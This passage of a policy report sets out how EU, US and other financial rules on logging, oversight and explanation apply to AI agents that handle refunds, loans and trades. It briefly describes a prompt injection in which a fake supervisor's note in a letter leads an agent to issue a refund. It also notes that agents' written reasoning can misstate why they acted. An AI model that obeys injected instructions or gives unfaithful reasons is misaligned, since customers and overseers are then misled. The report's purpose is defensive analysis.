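Stated reasons are still worth recording because they can give an investigator a starting point. If the agent writes that a supervisor's note in the hotel's letter authorised a refund, the investigator knows to look for a prompt injection. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring written reasoning misses some misbehaviour but is useful alongside other safeguards. In earlier work cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasons may therefore be more informative about some dangerous influences than the average rates suggest, although this result comes from one model solving logic puzzles.

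The bank also needs a record of what its agent told people. If a customer complains that the agent gave a false reason for refusing a refund, the exact wording is evidence, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its decision. The log should label the agent's wording as the model's statement and store it separately from the facts that the guardrail uses. Otherwise, the sentence "the supervisor approved this" could later be mistaken for an actual approval.

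## Logging, oversight and explanation under European Union law

When a bank's AI agent declines a loan, EU law can require the bank to keep a log of the case, have a competent person oversee the agent, and explain the decision to the applicant. Three laws matter most here. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with computer failures and technology suppliers in finance.

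The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. A bank that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* gives the two entries that matter most to banks and insurers. The first covers evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, except to detect fraud. The second covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

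The refund agent from earlier sections would therefore not be high-risk, although it moves money. An agent that decides whether the same customer may borrow €500 would be high-risk, and so would an insurer's agent that prices her life insurance. An agent that prices her car insurance would not.

A bank cannot easily avoid high-risk classification by rearranging its software. According to the law firm William Fry, a system that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that agents supplying data to a decision-making system count as part of that system. If one agent reads payslips, another calculates a score and a third decides, all three are high-risk. Adding human approval does not avoid the classification either, because it does not change the system's purpose, as Arthur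 Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains.

The Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only sorts loan documents might qualify, but the exception never covers a system that profiles people, as a credit-scoring agent does. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons.

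The Act also covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. A formal guardrail that applies rules written entirely by people would probably fall outside this definition on its own, but the agent it controls would not. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, says the Commission's guidelines will determine whether the Act covers insurers' life and health pricing models.

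### How a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

Many firms buy agents that can do almost any office task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify such an agent based on everything the provider says about it, including in its manual, contracts and advertising. If these present the agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A ban on credit scoring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure shows the agent assessing a mortgage.

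Even if the provider has properly excluded credit scoring, the deployer can make the agent high-risk. Suppose a bank buys an agent to answer customers' emails and then instructs it to assess loan applications. Under Article 25, the bank has changed the agent's intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, even if it has not retrained the model or changed any code.

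The original supplier must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. A supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and the bank could then have to document a system without the information it needs. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools, so the bank should agree terms with its suppliers before the agent assesses its first loan.

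The guidelines are still a draft and not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What an agent platform would have to produce

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended this year. The articles do not mention tool calls or guardrails, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of what these provisions would mean for an agent.

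| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | What the platform would have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Record events automatically throughout the system's life | Entries for tool calls, guardrail verdicts, approvals, and changes of model or policy |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | A manual with tested accuracy, known risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs |
| 14 | Let people oversee the system while it is in use | A review screen, a way to override decisions, and a stop control |
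| 19, 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Storage with deletion dates, and a way to give authorities access |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Alerts, preserved evidence, and a report to the authorities |

**Logging.** Article 12 lists the exact fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For a credit agent, it states only the purposes the log must serve, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications and monitoring the system in use. A log of final decisions alone would hardly be enough, because an investigator could not tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong rule or wrong data.

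A platform that keeps a tamper-evident record does more than Articles 12 and 15 explicitly require. Article 12 does not require hash chains, signatures or outside timestamps. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, but that requirement would not stop a bank from rewriting its own log.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy, and how the system can help explain its output. For an agent, the instructions should include the error rates of any neural guardrail and the kinds of prompt injection that got through in tests. If a formal guardrail has a proof, they should also list the proof's assumptions, since the deployer has to keep many of them true.

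**Oversight.** Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the agent be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. It does not require a person to approve every decision. For a loan agent, a safe state might mean that every unfinished application goes back to a queue for employees. Stopping the agent after it has recorded a refusal but before it has written to the applicant would leave her waiting for an answer.

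The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning may not be enough, because Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people can have every means to intervene and still not do so. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. As evidence that it has done so, a bank could offer training records, the share of decisions its staff overturned, and results from planted test cases.

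Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a supplier hosts the agent, the bank should secure access to the logs by contract. Six months is short for a loan, since an applicant might complain after that. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so if the logs are deleted after six months, an investigator could have the system's documentation but no record of what it did. Data-protection law can require the bank to delete some material earlier, which is easier if it has stored personal data outside the permanent log.

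Serious incidents include those that lead to death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One wrongly declined loan would not normally qualify, but a pattern of refusals that discriminated by ethnic origin could. The provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

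Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. For an agent, this means preserving the model version, instructions and policy, which could be difficult if an outside supplier updates the model without notice. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the Commission has issued draft guidance and a template for these reports.

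Deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and must tell applicants that they are using it.

### Special rules for financial institutions

Banks and insurers already have to follow detailed EU rules on internal governance, so the AI Act treats those that comply as meeting the deployer's duty to monitor the system and most of the provider's duty to have a quality management system. They must still set up the risk management, post-release monitoring and incident reporting that the AI Act requires. They keep their agents' logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so their supervisors can examine the logs along with those records.

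A bank must still comply with Articles 12 and 14, so its credit agent needs automatic logs and people must be able to overrule it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that national authorities remain competent for financial institutions in cases where the EU's AI Office would otherwise supervise the system. The bank will therefore deal mostly with regulators it already knows.

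### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
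| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and life and health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The transparency duties apply to many agents that are not high-risk. The provider of an agent that deals directly with customers must design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied to refund agents in the EU, for example, since August. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that only the duty to mark generated content had a four-month grace period, which has now ended.

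The high-risk rules will apply to a credit agent already in use on 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore delay compliance for much longer by launching its agent in November 2027 and leaving its design unchanged. In practice, the delay may be short, because banks often replace models and add tools. Whether replacing only the model counts as a significant change in design could make a large difference to a bank's costs.

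### Late standards and the argument over the delay

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of traceability, and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A system that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. That standard gives banks limited help because they can meet most of the quality management duty through financial law, and they still have no harmonised standard for what an agent's log should contain.

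Lawmakers' main reasons for the postponement were that the standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the Council of the EU text, starting on time would have put the rules' effectiveness at risk and raised costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

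Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Omnibus delay leaves the underlying problems unsolved. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one may be almost useless in another. Too few organisations are qualified to assess systems that fall under several laws, and the division of work between authorities remains unclear. A provider waiting for a standard now may still be waiting when the new deadline arrives.

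Others object to the delay for different reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the EU should have worked on standards and enforcement instead of reopening the law before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* points out that standards are voluntary, since providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Caroli considers the missing authorities the bigger problem because the law cannot work without national enforcement.

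Raposo's criticism of the standards seems right, but the shortage of assessors seems less relevant to credit agents because their providers check their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. The delay will help banks only if the missing guidance arrives early enough to use. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after their release, three months before the rules for credit agents begin.

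A bank also has little reason to wait, because the purposes that Article 12 sets for logs are already clear and the GDPR and DORA already apply to lenders.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender relying on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

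According to guidance from European data-protection authorities, a bank can't stop its decisions from being "solely" automated just by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A log showing that an employee confirmed 200 refusals in ten minutes would be good evidence that the decisions were still solely automated.

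The Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

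The same reasoning could apply to a chain of agents. If a supplier's agent scores applicants and the bank's agent nearly always follows the score, the supplier may be making an automated decision too. The bank should therefore record the score, who produced it, and how often its own decisions differ from the score.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that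 information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for a bank whose agent writes its own reasons, because simply forwarding those reasons to the applicant risks giving her a false explanation. Rerunning the agent with one input changed at a time, as in the previous section, comes closer to the kind of answer the Court described.

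Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation once the high-risk rules apply. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR will probably remain the main source of the right to an explanation for fully automated refusals.

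### Incidents and suppliers under DORA

DORA has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers all their computer systems, including agents that are not high-risk.

A firm must record every incident that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services, and report the major ones to its supervisor. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as the number of customers affected, the duration, the data lost and the cost. Repeated small incidents with the same apparent cause can count as one major incident. This matters for agents because one faulty tool description can cause the same small error thousands of times.

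The deadlines are much shorter than under the AI Act. A firm must send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. A bank that needs a week to reconstruct what its agent did would miss the first two deadlines.

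DORA also makes the bank fully responsible for services it buys from technology suppliers, which would include a hosted model. The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for these services. Each contract must cover terms such as where the supplier processes data, how the bank gets its data back, and how the supplier helps during incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving that supplier. For an agent, the plan should include testing the guardrail and the agent with a replacement model, because two models can behave very differently when given the same instructions.

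### One declined loan under all three laws

Suppose a bank in Ireland launches a credit agent in January 2028. A customer applies for €8,000. With no employee looking at the case, the agent reads her payslips, obtains a score of 480 from a credit agency, and declines her application because the bank requires at least 500.

Under the AI Act, the bank must already have assessed the agent's likely effect on fundamental rights and must tell her that it uses AI. Its log should show her score, the minimum in force that day, the model version and the tool call that recorded the refusal.

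She asks for an explanation under the GDPR. She would learn almost nothing from "Your application did not meet our criteria." The bank could tell her it requires a score of 500 and hers was 480. If the agency establishes that two missed phone bills lowered her score by 50 points, she also learns that she would have passed without them. Under the SCHUFA ruling, she can ask the agency directly, because the bank relied so heavily on its score.

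The loan applicant replies that the phone bills belonged to someone else with the same name. The bank must have her reply considered by an employee who has the power to reverse the decision. The employee finds the mistake and approves the loan. The log should keep both the original refusal and the correction.

DORA does not apply to the review of her case, but the bank should list both the credit agency and the model's supplier in its register if they provide it with technology services. Suppose the connection to the credit agency starts returning a score of zero for anyone whose score is missing, and over three days the agent wrongly declines 400 of the 3,000 people who use the service. This affects more than 10% of the service's customers and lasts longer than 24 hours, so if the bank's lending service counts as critical, the incident is probably major.

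The bank notices the fault at nine on Monday morning and classifies it as major at three that afternoon. It must send the first notification by seven that evening. If it sends the notification at seven, the fuller report is due by seven on Thursday evening.

The AI Act may also require a report. Where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 limits its AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The fault could be such a breach because missing scores are probably most common among people who have recently moved to the country, which could make it discrimination by ethnic origin. To find out, the bank needs to identify all 400 applicants and work out whom the fault affected most. It must also give each of the 400 a new decision.

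A guardrail that treated a missing score as an error, as LeanGuard does with missing data, could have held all 400 cases for an employee, but only if the score had reached it as missing. Once the connection had turned the missing score into a zero, the guardrail would have processed it as an ordinary number below 500 and allowed the refusal.

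## United States rules for banks and securities firms

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Banks and brokers that use agents have to follow older laws on lending, trading and record-keeping, and the guidance that accompanies these laws is mostly non-binding. A bank that uses an agent for credit decisions therefore has to follow strict rules when it explains a refusal, but few specific rules on how it tests the agent.

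### What the model risk guidance leaves out

From 2011, American bank regulators shared a set of principles for managing models, such as the formulas banks use to score loan applicants. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced those principles with new guidance. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

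The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank's credit agent relies on a conventional scorecard and a formal guardrail, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent. It also excludes the guardrail, because the guardrail only applies rules. Among neural guardrails, a small statistical classifier that estimates the chance of fraud would probably be covered, while a language model doing the same job probably would not.

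Excluding agents from the guidance leaves banks without a common reference point for them, but it doesn't relieve banks of any legal duty, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC states in its bulletin that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and it expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

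There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out. Banks traditionally validate a model before they use it and then monitor it, but a supplier may update the language model behind an agent several times a year. Detailed rules written in April could have been out of date by autumn. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026).

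A commentary in American Banker argues that the exclusion in SR 26-2 leaves open who governs agents, and that every department from procurement to internal audit now has to update its assumptions. Its author asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

The critics seem right about accountability. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but an agent needs a named owner, a list of permitted actions and a usable log whichever model it runs on. The guidance also has an odd scope, since it covers a model that picks customers for a marketing letter but not an agent that can move their money. Harker (2026) is less worried, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

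The April bulletin also said that a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". In mid-May, the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised a report that still described the request as planned.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for all AI, from programs that draft memos to agents that decide on loans. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out.

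The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's (OCC) supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence imposes no new duties on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no enforceable standards but shows what examiners may consider. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

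Many banks will probably follow the framework anyway. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Examiners already raise AI in every routine examination (Tolomia, 2026). The OCC can also act against unsafe or unsound practices under existing law, so an examiner can object to a dangerous agent without relying on the framework.

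The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A refund agent that pays twice creates an operational risk, and a credit agent that gives false reasons for a refusal creates a compliance risk. A bank should manage each as it manages other risks of the same kind.

The framework groups 16 components into six "pillars". Suppose an American bank runs the refund agent from earlier sections with a $200 limit. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what the bank could show an examiner.

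| Pillar | What it concerns | Possible evidence for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may execute | A list of its tools, its $200 limit and the data it may read |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | An estimate of the losses from duplicate or misdirected refunds |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | The guardrail's rules and the approval step |
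| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named owner who receives reports of blocked calls |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | A tested stop control and employees who can take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results, the audit trail and independent reviews |

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after any material change. Repeating it after a change could catch problems like the one with the goodwill-credit tool described earlier, which let the agent compensate a customer twice without breaking the refund rule. The framework also suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker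 could exploit.

The framework uses "human in the loop" in the usual sense. A human on the loop must actively monitor the agent and have the authority and practical ability to intervene. At 1,000 refunds an hour, a faulty rule could pay out up to $200,000 in an hour, and a person watching a list of transactions could not prevent it. To meet this definition, the bank would need something like an automatic alert and a cap on total refunds per hour.

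**Documentation and internal audit** belong to the assurance pillar, along with testing and supplier management. Internal auditors could replay a month of the agent's log against the refund rules and compare the log with the payments system. The people who wrote the rules should not do this review alone, because they may repeat their own misreadings. The framework prescribes nothing, so a bank can choose its log's format, but an auditor who did not build the agent has to be able to use the log.

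### Which tier the refund agent belongs in

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster also lists reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions as factors.

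A bank with three tiers of its own could apply these factors as follows.

| Use | If it goes wrong | Who acts | Plausible tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts internal memos | An employee can correct the draft | The employee | Low |
| Agent that refunds up to $200 | Each loss is small, but the agent can repeat it many times | The agent | Middle |
| Agent that decides on loans | People lose access to credit, perhaps unlawfully | The agent | High |

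The refund agent would move to a higher tier if the bank raised its limit to $20,000 or let it send money to new accounts, even if the model stayed the same. It would nominally move to a lower tier if a person approved every refund. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives reason for caution about relying on human approval, so a bank that puts an agent in a lower tier because people approve its actions should measure how often those people catch a bad action.

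### State examiners and outside suppliers

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. Many state-supervised banks are small, so the April guidance would have had limited relevance for them even if it had included agents, but they can use the playbook to prepare for an examiner's questions.

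A small bank is also likely to buy its agent, and the supplier then holds much of the evidence. Under guidance from 2023, a bank stays responsible for work it outsources. The guidance recommends that banks investigate a supplier before signing, monitor it afterwards, and plan how to end the relationship. For an agent, the contract should give the bank access to complete logs, notice before the supplier changes the model, and a right to audit. The EU's DORA makes many such contract terms compulsory, whereas the American guidance only recommends them.

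The guidance may soon change. On 11 September 2026, four federal agencies asked for comments on a new version, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They also issued a statement about how community banks deal with core service providers, the companies whose software runs the banks' accounts. This matters for agents because a guardrail can prevent duplicate refunds only if the core provider's system reliably reports earlier ones.

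### How brokers must store records

Brokers have firmer rules about records. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets out how to keep them. For each customer order, for example, a broker must record the terms, the account, and when it received and executed the order, and must keep that record for three years. In 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities paid the SEC $125 million for failing to preserve business messages that employees had sent from personal devices.

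Until the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in 2022, a broker that kept records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. A broker can now use either that kind of storage or an ordinary system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail.

Suppose a customer asks a broker's AI agent for 100 shares and the agent buys 1,000. An employee later tries to change the record to show that the customer asked for 1,000. In unalterable storage, the original record stays in place and the employee can only add another. Under the audit-trail option, the employee can edit the record, but the system must save every change and deletion, its date and time, and, where applicable, who made it. The system must also keep whatever is needed to re-create the original record.

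A hash chain alone would not satisfy the audit-trail option, because it could reveal that someone had changed the record but could not restore the original entry. The broker also has to keep the earlier version. For the same reason, a broker can't delete a customer's letter and keep only its hash while the rule still requires the letter.

Neither option requires the broker to deposit a hash with an outside service. The rule does require the system to verify automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, and a senior officer or an outside party must commit to giving regulators access. But if the agent's software wrote an incorrect "1,000" from the start, the system would preserve the false record, and an investigator would need the customer's original message to find the error.

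The word "individual" also fits agents awkwardly. If an agent corrects a record, the broker should save the agent's identity and the name of the employee whose authority it was using, neither of which a shared account would show.

### Which parts of an agent's work are records

The SEC's rules cover orders and communications about the broker's business, whatever technology the broker uses. They don't mention prompts or tool calls. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers under the SEC, confirmed in a 2024 notice that its own rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The next table applies the existing categories to an agent.

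| Material | Is it a required record? |
|---|---|
| A customer's message about an order, and the agent's reply | Yes, as communications about the broker's business |
| A supervisor's approval of the reply | Yes, because the rule covers approvals of communications |
| An order the agent places for a customer | Yes, with the details required for any order |
| An employee's prompt to an internal research tool | Unclear |
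| Tool results, guardrail verdicts and the model's written reasoning | Not as such, though some may belong to another required record |

It is unclear whether the rule covers an employee's prompt to an agent. The rule includes internal communications, but lawyers can disagree about whether a person can "communicate" with software. A request to summarise a company's annual report resembles a web search, which hardly anyone would call a communication. "Sell 500 of this customer's shares before noon" resembles an instruction to a colleague. It would be strange if the broker had to keep that sentence when an employee sent it to a trader but could delete it when the employee sent it to an agent.

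FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used. It warns that results can be hard to trace when an agent takes many steps, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and use guardrails to restrict them. The report creates no new legal requirements, including any requirement to keep a record of every prompt.

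It seems sensible for a broker to keep the full trace whenever an agent places an order or writes to a customer, for as long as the broker must keep the order or message. The broker could delete traces of routine internal research sooner, if its lawyers are satisfied that these are not required records. Keeping every trace that long would mean storing a great deal of personal data and having to search it in every investigation.

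### A guardrail that the law already requires

American law already requires guardrail-like checks on orders sent to a stock exchange. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to a market must have systems that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside appropriate limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt to "avoid duplicate orders" would not satisfy the rule.

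The SEC first enforced its market access rule after an accident at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty. No language model was involved, but an AI agent with a trading tool could fail in the same way, and a check on the number and total value of orders would limit the damage whatever the cause.

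These checks cannot establish that the customer wanted the trade. If the agent buys 100 shares of the wrong company at a normal price, the order passes. To catch this error, the broker would need a separate control, such as asking the customer to confirm the exact order.

### Giving specific reasons for refusing credit

US law on credit denials is older and more precise than most rules on AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that denies credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

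Regulation B expressly bars a lender from citing only its internal policies, or only the applicant's failure to reach the required score, as the reason for its decision. The official commentary adds that the stated reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one.

For a scorecard, the commentary describes a method that a program can carry out. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons for denial.

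| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 110 | 160 | 50 |
| Debt compared with income | 95 | 125 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 115 | 120 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 100 | 97 | none |

The lender could tell her that the main reasons were her missed payments on existing loans and debts that were too high for her income. It should not mention her time in her current job, which counted slightly in her favour.

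Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons for denying credit or changing its terms, but a lender can't just tick the nearest one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues the regulation, applied this to AI in a 2023 circular. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague. The circular is only guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on it.

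The duty is much harder to meet if a language model makes the decision directly. The model produces no points to compare, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that influenced the decision. They may also be incomplete, as Arunkumar found. A lender could test the reasons by rerunning the case with one input changed, but would have to do so for every refusal. A better design would have the agent collect and check the documents, and leave the decision to a scorecard or explicit rules.

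Even then, the agent can cause a wrong refusal. Suppose it misreads a monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500. The scorecard correctly calculates that the applicant's debts are too high for that income, and the notice accurately describes the factor used, but the underlying fact is false. The log should therefore contain:

- the date on which the application was complete, and the documents the agent received
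- each value the agent extracted, with its source
- the version of the scorecard or rules, and the points for each factor
- the reasons selected, the exact notice and the date it went out

With this log, an employee can trace "debts too high" back to the payslip and find the mistake. Under Regulation B, the lender must keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons until 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. The recorded information seems to include anything the agent looked up through a tool and used in the decision, even if it never appeared on the application form. The 25-month period is more than four times the six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act.

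If the refusal relied on a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency, provide any credit score it used, and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The log must also show which report the agent obtained, because an agent that consulted two agencies might otherwise send the applicant to the wrong one.

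| Rule or document | Legal force | Record it demands or suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | None for agents |
| OCC examiner framework | Not enforceable; helps examiners | Suggests documenting permitted uses, risks, controls and tests |
| State examiners' playbook | Optional tool for examiners | Lists documents that examiners may ask for |
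| Guidance on outside suppliers | Not enforceable; new version proposed in September 2026 | Suggests records of supplier checks, contracts and monitoring |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Binding on brokers | Orders and business communications, in unalterable storage or with an audit trail that can re-create the original |
| FINRA oversight report for 2026 | Creates no new duties | Suggests logs of prompts, outputs, model versions and agents' actions |
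| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding on brokers with market access | A written description of the controls, and evidence of regular reviews |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Binding on lenders | The application, the information used and the specific reasons, for 25 months in consumer cases |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Binding on lenders that use credit reports | A notice to the applicant that names the agency and gives any score used |

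## Rules for financial firms in the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Britain, like the United States, has no law specifically for AI agents, so its regulators apply existing rules to them. Canada's banking regulator has rewritten its guideline on models to cover AI, and Singapore's central bank has issued guidelines that explicitly cover agents.

### How existing British rules apply to agents

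The FCA regulates what a firm does for its customers, whatever technology it uses. If a bank's AI agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the bank is as responsible as if an employee had done it. These rules don't go out of date whenever the technology changes, but nobody wrote them with agents in mind. A bank has to work out for itself, for example, whether a customer has consented to a payment that her software ordered.

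The FCA has mostly kept to this approach. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the regulator was calling for tougher AI rules. By October, the FCA was adding six recommendations from its review of AI in retail finance to existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

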